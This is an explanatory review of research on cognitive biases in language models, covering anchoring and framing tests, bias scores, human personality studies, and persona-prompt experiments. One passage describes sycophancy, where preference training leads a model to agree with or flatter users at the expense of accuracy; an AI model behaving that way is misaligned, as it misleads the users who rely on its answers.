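# Cognitive Biases and Personality-like Traits in Language Models, and Debiasing During Training

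## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make some of the systematic errors that psychologists have found in people. An irrelevant number in a question pulls their estimates towards it, and rewording a question can change which option they select. Some researchers believe that these errors accompany something like a personality, a set of dispositions that differs from one model to the next, and that developers could remove the errors through training.

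*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) includes a test for one such error, anchoring. The model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company who must decide how much of the testing equipment to assign to a new protocol. One version of the prompt ends with "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" and a list of options from 0% to 100%. The other version puts an extra question before that one: "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" Nothing in the story supports 74%, so if the model assigns more equipment in the second version, the number has anchored its answer.

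The design goes back to a 1974 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. It described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. Those who had seen 10 guessed 25 percent, and those who had seen 65 guessed 45 percent, as Teovanović (2019) recounts in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*. These people could see that the wheel's number was arbitrary, but a model has no such evidence about the 74%. A sensible employee might take the same question from a boss as a hint, so some of what the test counts as anchoring could be a reasonable reading of the conversation. This objection is weaker for tests of the framing effect, where the two versions give the same facts in different words, such as a 90% survival rate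 or a 10% mortality rate for a treatment.

A cognitive bias is a systematic deviation from a correct or consistent answer, caused by something that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number or a change of wording. The deviation must be systematic, so a model that answers 40% on one occasion and 60% on the next, for no reason, is erratic but not biased. The definition includes consistency because many of these questions have no correct answer. For example, nobody can say what share of the equipment the new protocol deserves, but the share should not depend on an irrelevant number.

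### The bias score

The most widely used measure comes from Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They built 30,000 pairs of prompts, 1,000 for each of 30 biases, around 200 management scenarios, and gave them to 20 models. Each model answers the plain version (the control) and the version with the biasing element (the treatment) in separate calls, so neither answer can influence the other. In a random half of the tests the options run in reverse order, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. The score in its usual form is

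score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ is the answer to the control, a₂ is the answer to the treatment, and k is either 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction.

Suppose a model assigns 50% of the equipment in the plain version and 70% after the question about 74%. With k = −1, the score is −(50 − 70)/70, or about 0.29. If the model instead answered 70% in the plain version and 50% after the question, it would have moved away from the anchor, and the score would be about −0.29. Scores range from −1 to 1, and zero means the two answers are the same.

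Dividing by the larger answer keeps the score within those limits, but it has a side effect. A shift of 20 points from 10% to 30% scores 0.67, while the same 20 points from 70% to 90% score 0.22. The general form of the measure adds a further choice, since it compares distances from two reference points, y₁ and y₂:

score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

If both reference points are 80% and k = 1, the answers of 50% and 70% lie 30 and 10 points away, and the score is 20/30, or 0.67. The same behaviour scored 0.29 before. The sign of a bias score is therefore easier to trust than its size, and sizes are hard to compare between studies that set the measure up differently.

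We can learn almost nothing from a single pair of prompts, because a model that picks options at random will often produce large positive and large negative scores. These cancel out only over many pairs, and the random baseline of Malberg and colleagues did average zero. The 20 models they tested averaged 0.39 on anchoring, ranging from −0.05 for the small WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show how strong anchoring is in current models.

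A model's bias profile is the list of its scores on many biases. Itzhak and colleagues call this list a bias vector. They treat each model as a point in a space with one dimension per bias, so they can check which models lie close together.

### Traits, questionnaires and training

A trait is a disposition that shows itself across many situations and differs between individuals. For example, an extraverted person is talkative at parties, at work and on trains, rather than just at one party. The word implies nothing about inner experience when applied to a model.

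The standard account of human personality is the Big Five. Openness is curiosity and a readiness to take up new ideas. Conscientiousness covers organisation, responsibility and attention to detail, and extraversion covers sociability and energy. Agreeableness means trust, empathy and cooperation. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and changeable moods, and low scorers are emotionally stable. Psychologists usually measure these traits by self-report, in which people rate how well statements describe them. A common short inventory, the NEO-FFI, has 60 items, 12 for each trait. Researchers can put the same items to a language model, but its self-report is harder to interpret, partly because of response bias, a tendency to pick one end of a scale or one labelled option regardless of the question.

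The sources of a model's dispositions depend on how developers build it. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Most of that text is human writing, so it contains human errors of judgement and discussions of those errors. Later, instruction tuning uses example requests and answers to turn this text predictor into a model that responds to users. Preference training then rewards answers that people prefer, or that a model of their judgements scores highly.

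People often like to hear that they are right, so preference training can produce sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with anchoring, because a model may give the same higher allocation whether it is responding to a user who seems to have 74% in mind or drifting towards any number in its prompt. An experimenter could separate them by attributing the number once to the user and once to a random draw. A purely sycophantic shift should disappear in the second case.

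### Three claims

The idea that models have biased personalities that training can correct combines three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The first is that a model's biases are stable. One test is to split the scenarios into two halves and compute a bias profile for each. The claim gains support if the two profiles agree, and if a model's profiles across rewordings and reordered options are more like each other than like those of other models. It loses support if scores change sign whenever a scenario is reworded. A stricter test is to repeat the training with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training, and check whether the same profile returns.

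Stability in this sense requires more than a strong average effect. If every model anchored at 0.4, anchoring would be a robust finding but would not distinguish one model from another. Psychologists have found the same problem in people. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cites it as the "reliability paradox", in which large, robust effects are often poor measures of individuals.

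The second claim is that biases vary with traits. Testing it requires a measure of the trait that does not depend on the bias tests. The claim gains support if more agreeable models show more anchoring, and if this pattern holds in new scenarios and in models that were not used to find it. Correlations near zero, or positive in one family of models and negative in another, would count against it. Having few models makes the claim hard to test. With 20 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the conventional 5 percent level. Models from one developer also share training data, so 20 models provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would. A better test is to change the trait in a single model and measure how its biases change, when the trait can be changed without altering anything else.

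The third claim is that training can reduce biases. Evidence for it would be a score that moves towards zero on new scenarios and on held-out biases (those not used in training), while the score of a comparison model given the same amount of unrelated training does not change. If the score improves only on the trained question format, the model has learned the format rather than become less biased. Two other outcomes could be mistaken for success. The score could become negative, which replaces one bias with its opposite. The model could also learn to ignore every number in a prompt, including relevant ones. For example, if the scenario said that the protocol needs 74% of the equipment, a good manager would use that figure.

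The third claim can be true when the second is false. Ten models might all score 0.4 on anchoring while their agreeableness varies widely, so the trait would not predict the bias. If a developer then trained each model on pairs of prompts, one with an anchor and one without, and rewarded it for giving the same answer to both, all ten scores might fall to 0.1. The training would have reduced the bias even though no trait played a part. The reverse can also happen. If the same pretraining text made models both agreeable and prone to anchoring, the two would be correlated across models, but training away the agreeableness could leave the anchoring unchanged.

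The second claim matters in practice because, if it holds and the link is causal, adjusting one trait might shift many biases at once. If it fails, developers have to work on the biases themselves.

### Three meanings of "trait"

Researchers who write about personality in models do not all mean the same thing by it, and the second claim changes with the meaning.

The simplest experiments assign a trait through a persona prompt, which instructs a model to act as someone with that trait. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) runs bias tests on models in character, and Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) do much the same with models that rate the relevance of documents. Only the input changes between personas, not the model. If anchoring rises when a model plays an agreeable person, the increase may reflect a disposition, or the model may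 be reproducing how people expect agreeable characters to behave. Such results bear on how users should word their prompts, but they are weak evidence about what a model is like without an assigned persona.

Researchers can also define a trait as a questionnaire score. They give the model the questionnaire without assigning it a role, then add up its answers. This method is the closest to practice in human psychology, and it inherits the assumption that self-reports match behavior. Decades of research support that assumption for people, up to a point, but it needs to be tested separately for models.

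The remaining sense, a disposition that training has produced, matters most for the hope of debiasing through traits. A developer changes the model's internal parameters so that it behaves more cautiously, for example, in many situations without being instructed to. This is the only sense in which the experimenter alters the model itself and not just its input or its description of itself. A model could score high on agreeableness in one sense and low in another, so a finding about personas does not carry over to trained dispositions without further evidence.

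### Traits and biases in people

Papers on language models often treat the link between personality and bias in humans as settled. He and Liu assume that personality traits significantly affect how biases appear in human decisions, and Chen and colleagues state that openness generally reduces several biases, including anchoring. The larger human studies do not support this for anchoring.

Schindler, Querengässer and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes Factors show evidence against systematic relationships between the anchoring effect*, went through the earlier reports on personality and anchoring and found them in conflict. One tied stronger anchoring to high openness, another to low openness. Conscientiousness had come out as a risk in one study and as a protection in another. They then tested about 1,000 people, mostly young German medical students, on four questions with a high or a low anchor,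 such as the year of Leonardo da Vinci's birth. Anchoring was plain to see: the average guess was 1487 after the low anchor and 1616 after the high one. Its correlations with the five traits were these:

| Trait | Correlation with anchoring |
|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.036 |
| Extraversion | 0.007 |
| Openness | −0.067 |
| Agreeableness | 0.039 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.015 |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 would be none. For four of the traits, the data were at least 11 times more probable if no relationship existed than if one did. For openness the ratio was only 2.7, which is weak evidence against a relationship. Cheek and Norem reached the same result in *Are Big Five Traits and Facets Associated With Anchoring Susceptibility?*, using 945 people and a preregistered analysis plan. They found no significant relationship between anchoring and any trait or narrower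 facet of a trait.

One exception is Teovanović's study, which tested 236 students on 24 questions. It found a correlation of 0.24 between openness and anchoring, and nothing significant for the other four traits. The more open students anchored more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if openness protected against the bias. All his measures of personality and ability together explained about 5 percent of the differences in anchoring between students. His procedure may explain why his result differs from the others. The students first gave their own estimate, then saw the anchor, then could revise. Röseler and colleagues argue that this format measures how far people move from their own view towards outside advice, rather than anchoring. Open people might plausibly move further towards such advice, which would produce the correlation he found.

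A near-zero correlation can also result from poor measurement. Röseler and colleagues pooled 41 studies with 9,825 participants and found that a person's susceptibility on one anchoring question barely predicts their susceptibility on another, with an average correlation of about 0.13. By the standard formula for combining test items, a score based on four such questions has a reliability of roughly 0.37, where 1 means no measurement error. If the personality questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as about 0.16, which a sample of 1,000 could still detect. So the large studies make a strong link between the Big Five and anchoring unlikely, but they do not rule out a weak one.

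Adding questions makes a measure more reliable. Teovanović's 24 items had an average correlation of only 0.11 with one another, but together they reached a reliability of 0.71. Experiments on models have a clear advantage here, because a researcher can put 1,000 pairs of questions to a model in separate calls, whereas a student tires after a few dozen estimates and may remember the first version of a question when answering the second.

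Measurement is again the difficulty for framing. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of individual differences in bias. Of the 78 that used several items per task, only 14 reported how reliable their scores were. Most of the published reliability values were respectable (above 0.70), but they ranged from 0.17 to 0.85 for framing and from 0.03 to 0.76 for the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it). When researchers tested the same people twice, the two sets of framing scores correlated at 0.45 and 0.58. Correlations between personality and such unreliable scores deserve little trust, whether or not they suggest a link.

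### Do biases go together?

If some people were generally more biased than others, those who anchor strongly should also be more prone to sunk-cost and framing errors. Keith Stanovich and Richard West began research on this question in the late 1990s. Reviewing later work in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, Berthet (2021) reports that scores on bias tasks correlate only moderately with cognitive ability, and so weakly with one another that a general susceptibility to bias seems not to exist.

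The most careful single test is by Teovanovic, Knezevic and Stankov (2015), in *Individual differences in cognitive biases*. They measured seven biases in 243 students, including anchoring, overconfidence and the sunk cost effect, using multi-item scales that were reliable for all but hindsight bias. Correlations between the biases were below 0.20, and their correlations with intelligence and with a scale for openness and intellect were below 0.25. Measurement error cannot explain such low correlations, because correcting for it raises a correlation of 0.20 between two scales with a reliability of 0.70 only to about 0.29.

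Studies that add many biases into one total score run into the same problem. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, gave 13 bias tasks to 1,279 people and found that the tasks correlated only weakly. Berthet reports reliabilities of 0.37 and 0.23 for the two forms of their survey. Berthet and de Gardelle also cite work arguing that a common decision-making competence underlies several of the tasks. On the whole, though, a person's biases look more like separate quirks than signs of one underlying weakness.

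The second claim could still hold for language models. They are produced by a different process from people, so their biases could cluster where human biases do not. But the human evidence gives no reason to expect a strong link, so experiments on models have to establish one directly. The human evidence is also a reason to report each bias separately as well as the average, which could stay the same while individual biases moved in opposite directions.

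### Debiasing people

The human evidence is more favorable to the third claim. Teovanović lists several interventions that reduced anchoring in earlier experiments. One is to have people "consider the opposite" by looking for reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Another is to warn them about the effect beforehand, which closely resembles an awareness prompt (an instruction for a model to beware of cognitive bias). Giving people a reason to be accurate can also help.

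These three measures act at the moment of judgement. They make it plausible that anchoring can be reduced, but the third claim requires a change that lasts when nobody gives a warning. None of the measures depends on making people more open or more conscientious, so a training method that also targeted judgement directly could succeed even where the Big Five predict almost nothing about who anchors.

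## Bias profiles compared across models

People who anchor strongly are barely more prone to other biases, but models might be different. To find out, we first need to know whether each model has its own stable bias profile.

The 2024 benchmark by Malberg and colleagues allowed the first broad comparison. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the 20 models, and most average scores were in the direction seen in humans. The models differed much more on some biases than on others. Nearly all scored between 0.29 and 0.53 on framing, but on in-group bias (favouring members of one's own group), GPT-4o scored 0.00 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.85. Each score is based on 1,000 pairs of prompts, so chance can't explain a gap that wide.

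Malberg and colleagues also grouped the models by how similar their bias profiles were. Some model families, including Google's Gemma, grouped together, as did four of the largest models. We would expect this if training gave models recognisable profiles. But the grouping is based on a single set of scores, so we don't know whether the same groups would form with new scenarios.

### Model size and prompt detail

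Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases. They worked with psychologists on 220 scenario templates, filled in each template in 25 ways, and wrote each filled-in version at five levels of detail, for a total of 27,500 prompts per model. Because they ran some models at several randomness settings, they collected more than 2.8 million responses. One framing example is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Preferring the second counts as biased, because the first succeeds 89% of the time.

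Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The test has no control version, so these percentages are not bias scores. A model that guesses will often pick the biased option, so part of the 57.3% may reflect confusion rather than bias. The measure also can't go below zero, so a model that leans in the opposite direction from the human error looks resistant to it.

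Larger models gave fewer biased answers, up to a point. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average rate of biased answers fell from 57.3% at 0.5 billion parameters to 38.9% at 7 billion and 30.6% at 32 billion, then stayed at 30.6% at 72 billion. Knipper and colleagues also give a figure of 39.5% for the benefit of size, but their abstract describes it as a share of cases and their conclusion as a maximum reduction, so the Qwen2.5 comparison is easier to interpret.

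More detailed prompts reduced most biases. Availability bias (judging something likely because an example comes easily to mind) fell from 27.8% of answers at the lowest level of detail to 12.9% at the fourth. The exception was overattribution (blaming someone's character for behaviour that circumstances could explain), which rose from 33.3% at the lowest level to 47.7% at the third, a bigger increase than the 8.8% given in the abstract. Knipper and colleagues suspect that the extra details drew the models' attention to the misleading part of the story.

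### The same bias in a different test

GPT-4.1 gave biased answers to only 19% of the framing questions in this study, the seventh-lowest share among the 45 models. It did far worse in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026), where models chose between a safe option that keeps 200 of 600 at-risk people or other units for certain and a gamble that keeps either all or none. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option every time when the prompt described the outcomes as gains, but only 38% of the time when it described the same outcomes as losses.

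The two results are compatible because the tests require different things. A model can solve the surgeon problem by subtracting 11 from 100, but the choice between a sure thing and a gamble has no correct answer, so arithmetic doesn't keep the wording from affecting the model's choice. "Framing" in a bias profile can therefore refer to two largely unrelated abilities.

Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four of seven cards with further information about the options. Without cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini had similar gaps between the two wordings, at 62 and 60 percentage points, but with four cards GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points and GPT-4o-mini's rose to 66. The drop may not mean that GPT-4.1 became less sensitive to framing, because most of the cards counted against the gamble and could have pushed it to the safe option under either wording.

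There is decent evidence that models differ in their biases within a given benchmark, but much weaker evidence that a model's bias profile carries over to other benchmarks.

### Preferences and beliefs

A model's size and generation don't affect all biases in the same way. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families 16 classic questions, 100 times each. Six questions are about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. The other ten are about beliefs, such as estimates of probability, and most of these have a correct answer.

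One preference question has two scenarios. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both scenarios, so someone who cares only about final wealth should choose the same way both times. Most people take the sure option in the first scenario and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues call that pattern human-like and count taking the sure option both times as rational.

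Within each family, a large model was compared with its predecessor and with a smaller model of the same generation. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of each kind of answer.

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer against older | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Larger against smaller | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

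All of these changes are statistically significant except the 22-point one. Newer and larger models answered preference questions more like people and belief questions more rationally. Bini and colleagues conjecture that preference training causes the first trend, since it rewards answers that people like, and that more data and computing power cause the second. They did not test either explanation.

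The belief result partly held up in a forecasting task, where models saw a chart of a random series and predicted its next values. Large models estimated the persistence of shocks to the series fairly accurately, while small models overestimated it, as people do. But the large models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead instead of one.

These findings may not generalize. The 16 questions are famous, and the models have probably seen many of them in training, along with the answers. Asking the same question 100 times measures how consistently a model answers it, not how the model behaves on new questions. The models also date from 2022 to 2024, so the trend may not have continued.

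If some biases grow with scale while others shrink, the average can stay flat, which could help explain why Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's overall bias and its size or capability. This can't be the whole explanation, because the evidence is mixed even for anchoring alone. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites one study of 11 models in which the larger ones anchored less, and another in which stronger GPT models still anchored even when told to ignore the anchor.

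### Longer reasoning and reversed biases

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, which might let them notice that a number is irrelevant. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with 30 pairs of prompts from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. The tests covered seven models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. For the reasoning models, Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, and compared these models with models from the same family that did not reason. Each model answered each prompt ten times per setting.

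The limits did not control reasoning length well. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned more as its limit rose, but only up to an average of 620 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero, and the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens the models actually used.

Longer reasoning did not reliably make any model less biased. The reasoning models' scores were 0.031 larger in absolute value than their counterparts', a difference that could easily be chance. As Claude and GPT-5.1 reasoned more, their average scores became slightly more negative, moving further from the human direction. These results cover at most about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, so they can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning or in newer models.

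The more surprising result concerned the direction of the biases:

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval | Kraishan's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | Human direction, reliable |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Reversed, reliable |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | Reversed, directional only |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Reversed, directional only |
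| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Reversed, directional only |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | Absent |

Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains, and confirmation bias means favouring evidence for what one already believes. Escalation of commitment is closely related to the sunk cost fallacy. "Directional only" means all seven models leaned away from the human error, but five pairs of prompts per bias were too few to show that new prompts would give the same result. The study's own statistics firmly establish only the framing reversal.

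Even that reversal is doubtful. Chandramouli and Gernand found large framing effects in the human direction in all six of their models, between 27 and 79 points when the models had no cards. They also cite a study by Ge and colleagues of 20 models making risky choices, in which the conversational models were sensitive to framing and the reasoning models were not. Neither group showed a reversal, but Kraishan found one in non-reasoning models as well. The tasks differ, so these results do not directly contradict Kraishan's.

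The negative scores may also come from a sign error. Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, the reverse of the benchmark's formula, but reports applying the benchmark's k (the factor that sets the sign) as specified. If Kraishan did not flip k to match, scores that should be positive would come out negative. The sizes of the scores fit this explanation. Framing and loss aversion, the most negative biases in the table, had strongly positive averages in the benchmark (0.41 and 0.33), and the three weaker biases were also weaker in the benchmark. Anchoring is evidence against a sign error, because the error should have made it negative too, unless the benchmark sets anchoring's sign differently. Kraishan has released the prompts and code, so anyone could check by scoring a few answers by hand. Until someone does, it seems wise to treat these reversals as unconfirmed.

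Malberg and colleagues, however, found two biases that were strongly reversed on average: status quo bias (preferring to leave things as they are) and the disposition effect (selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen). In the status quo tests, their models preferred change. Jhang points out that other experimenters found the opposite, and that prompts on this topic often mix up several things, such as labelling an option as the current one and implying that somebody recommends it.

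### Do biases rise and fall together?

If one underlying trait made some models more biased than others, models that score high on one bias should tend to score high on the others. The opposite signs in Kraishan's table don't show whether they do, because a correlation depends on how models score relative to each other, not on whether their average score is above zero.

No one seems to have published correlations between cognitive biases across a large set of models, or a factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many scores. But Knipper and colleagues print the results for all 45 models, which is enough for a rough calculation. The right-hand column below covers only the nine models whose names give a size of 32 billion parameters or more.

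| Pair of biases | All 45 models | Nine large models |
|---|---|---|
| Framing and prospect theory | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Anchoring and framing | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Overattribution and representativeness | 0.07 | −0.52 |

(The prospect theory questions test whether a model avoids a possible loss at the cost of a better average return. Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype.)

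Some biases are clearly correlated across all 45 models, but small models do badly on most of the questions, which alone would produce positive correlations. Among the nine large models, the correlation between anchoring and framing disappears. Nine models are far too few for a precise estimate, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant, and all nine are built on either Qwen or Llama.

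The scores from Malberg and colleagues show the same pattern. Anchoring and framing correlate at 0.53 across 19 of their models (all but Llama 3.1 405B), but the correlation falls to 0.01 when two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and WizardLM-2 7B, are excluded. Llama 3.2 1B failed to choose an option in a third of the tests, so its low scores probably reflect incompetence more than freedom from bias.

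General ability is the most obvious explanation for what the scores have in common. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of 156 models on 10 capability benchmarks, in which a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. More capable models also tend to do better on many bias questions, such as the surgeon example. Evidence for a bias trait would require a common factor that remains after controlling for ability, and nobody appears to have tested for one.

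A comparison within one model family also suggests that one bias can change without another. DeepSeek took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained it further on the output of its reasoning model R1. Knipper and colleagues found that the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B gave biased answers to 63.5% of the framing questions, compared with 17.4% for the DeepSeek version. Their rates on anchoring were similar, at 29.7% and 31.0%. The R1 version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did only slightly better on framing than Llama 3.3.

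Measurements of models' internal activity show a similar pattern. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares the directions in that activity that correspond to different biases, where a similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Anchoring on an answer suggested by the user and anchoring on an answer presented as the model's own earlier choice had similarities between −0.25 and 0.40 in five models, but in the Qwen model, four biases had similarities of 0.72 to 0.85 with one another. Some models may therefore have a partly shared mechanism for certain biases, but this doesn't seem to be true of all models.

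### Why the target is zero

Rewarding a model for moving away from the typical human error reduces bias only while the model's score is positive, meaning it errs in the same direction as people. Suppose a model scores 0.4 on anchoring and −0.3 on status quo bias, and training lowers both scores by 0.4. The anchoring is gone, but the status quo score is now −0.7, and the model recommends change even more readily than before. Someone who checked only for human-like errors would count both changes as improvements.

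Rewarding the same answer to both versions of a question avoids this, whichever way the model used to lean. The evaluation should likewise look at the size of each score separately. But taking absolute values too early counts random variation as bias. In Malberg and colleagues' results, a program that picked options at random had an average absolute score of 0.54, higher than any of the 20 models, although its signed scores averaged zero. The evaluation should therefore average the signed scores over many pairs for each bias before taking absolute values.

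A score of zero is the right target only if both versions of the question call for the same answer. Kraishan suggests that a model that maximised expected payoff would produce the negative scores seen on loss aversion. If so, the two versions differ in a way that matters, a sensible model would not score zero, and training it to do so would make its decisions worse.

Warning a model about human error in general does not replace checking each bias. When Bini and colleagues told models to think like a rational investor, the share of rational answers to the preference questions rose by about 4 percentage points. They then added a summary of the mistakes people make about risk, with an instruction to avoid them. On the three questions where they tried this, the share of rational answers was 29 points lower than with the simpler instruction.

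## Giving a model a personality by prompt

An experimenter can run the same bias tests on one model with and without a prompt that assigns it a trait, so any change in the answers comes from the prompt and not from differences between models. It is harder to show that the trait described in the prompt caused the change.

### Four models and ten personas

He and Liu ran the most direct test, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Each model took the tests without a persona, with a persona for each Big Five trait, and with a "reversed" persona for each trait. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to 0.

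The tests for four of the eight biases came from a set of 13,465 prompts, mostly about university admissions, that Echterhoff and colleagues had built for an earlier study. In the anchoring test, the model sees one applicant's profile and the decision on it, then decides on a second applicant. The bias score is the second applicant's admission rate after an admission minus the rate after a rejection. The first decision could be a reasonable hint, like the boss's question about 74%, so a small positive score isn't clearly an error. In the framing test, the model decides either whether to admit a student or whether to reject the same student. In the status quo test, one of four candidates has worked with the decision-maker before. The group attribution test checks whether a model calls men good at maths more often than women with identical profiles.

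For the other four biases, He and Liu used GPT-4 to generate BiasEval, a set of 4,585 scenarios. The biases are risk aversion, the sunk cost fallacy, the decoy effect (an inferior third option makes a similar option look better) and the endowment effect (asking more for something one owns than one would pay to get it). Many of the scenarios repeat a story with different values, so they provide less evidence than 4,585 separate stories would. Some of the values also undermine the test. In the smartphone story, the decoy can cost $600 while the phone it is supposed to make look better costs $800, so a buyer who prefers the cheaper phone isn't making a mistake.

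He and Liu measure the effect of a persona as

mitigation = |b₀| − |bₚ|

where b₀ is the bias without a persona and bₚ is the bias with one. A positive result means that the persona brought the model closer to zero. For example, GPT-4o's anchoring score was 0.112 without a persona and 0.101 with a conscientious one, a mitigation of about 0.01. The same trait took Llama 3 8B from 0.059 to 0.371, a mitigation of −0.31. These are plain differences between two admission rates, unlike the normalised bias score of Malberg and colleagues.

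| Anchoring score | No persona | Conscientious | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.338 | 0.097 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.114 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.243 | −0.202 | −0.260 | −0.227 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.059 | 0.371 | 0.023 | 0.840 |

He and Liu report no significance tests. If roughly half of the 5,449 anchoring prompts in the original set followed each kind of decision, the sampling error of a score would be about 0.01. On that assumption, the conscientious persona's effect on GPT-4o is too small to interpret, but the jumps in Llama 3 8B are far too large to be chance. Persona prompts can therefore change these scores, but not in a consistent direction. Excluding sunk cost and group attribution, which hardly appeared in any model, the conscientious persona reduced bias in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and bias and the agreeable persona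 in 15, close to the 12 expected by chance.

The choice of model often affects bias more than the persona does. Llama 3 70B was more likely to admit a student after a rejection than after an admission, and its score stayed between −0.20 and −0.26 under all five ordinary personas. GPT-4o showed the opposite tendency under all five. This fits the idea that biases are fairly stable features of a model better than the idea that they follow its assigned personality.

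### Personas that admit everyone or no one

A bias score near zero can mean either that the model ignores the biasing element or that it gives the same answer to everything, and the second happens often in He and Liu's data.

In the clearest case, a framing test, GPT-4o admitted 44% of students under one wording and 50% under the other when it had no persona. With any of the five ordinary personas, it admitted between 1% and 4% under both. He and Liu count the smaller gap as effective mitigation, but a model that rejects almost every student can show little difference between wordings.

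In the anchoring test, by contrast, Llama 3 8B's extraverted, agreeable and open personas admitted every student who followed an admission and at least 95% of those who followed a rejection. Because these two rates are so close, all three personas count as slightly less anchored than the model without a persona.

The risk aversion results for Llama 3 70B are stranger. The open persona chose one of the two options every time, and the conscientious persona chose the other every time. These opposite choices both get a bias of zero and the maximum possible mitigation of 0.428. He and Liu don't report shuffling the options, so the model may even have chosen by letter, regardless of content. Constant answers also make the absence of a sunk cost effect hard to interpret. He and Liu list three of the models with no effect under any persona. Where they print the underlying rates, almost all are zero,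 which means the models almost never chose to continue, whether or not they had already spent money.

Even away from these extremes, the size of a large effect depends on the scale used to measure it. The agreeable persona tripled GPT-4o's anchoring score, from 0.112 to 0.338, but it also made the model much more lenient. Its admission rate rose from 24% to 67% after an admission and from 13% to 33% after a rejection. The ratio of the first rate to the second only rose from 1.9 to 2.0, so anchoring hardly changed by that measure. But the odds ratio, another standard way to compare two rates, rose from 2.1 to 4.1.

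### Opposite personas, same effect

He and Liu note with surprise that a persona and its reversal often don't have opposite effects on a model's biases. If agreeableness itself made a model anchor more, for example, a disagreeable persona should make it anchor less. Their tables allow 96 comparisons across anchoring, framing, the decoy effect, risk aversion and status quo bias, excluding missing values and exact zeros. In 57 of them, a trait and its reversal either both reduced the bias or both increased it.

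Some of the 57 cases are weaker evidence against a trait effect than others. Mitigation depends on the size of the bias but not its sign, so when a model starts near zero, a shift in either direction can make it look more biased. GPT-4o-mini started at 0.008 on anchoring, so shifts to 0.08 and −0.08 would both count as increases. In 31 cases, though, both personas reduced the bias, so they must have moved it in the same direction, towards zero. For example, GPT-4o-mini began with a decoy score of −0.385, and all ten personas brought it closer to zero.

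The simplest explanation is that any character description at the start of the prompt changes the answers, whatever its content. A persona with no strong traits could have tested this, but He and Liu compared their personas only with no persona.

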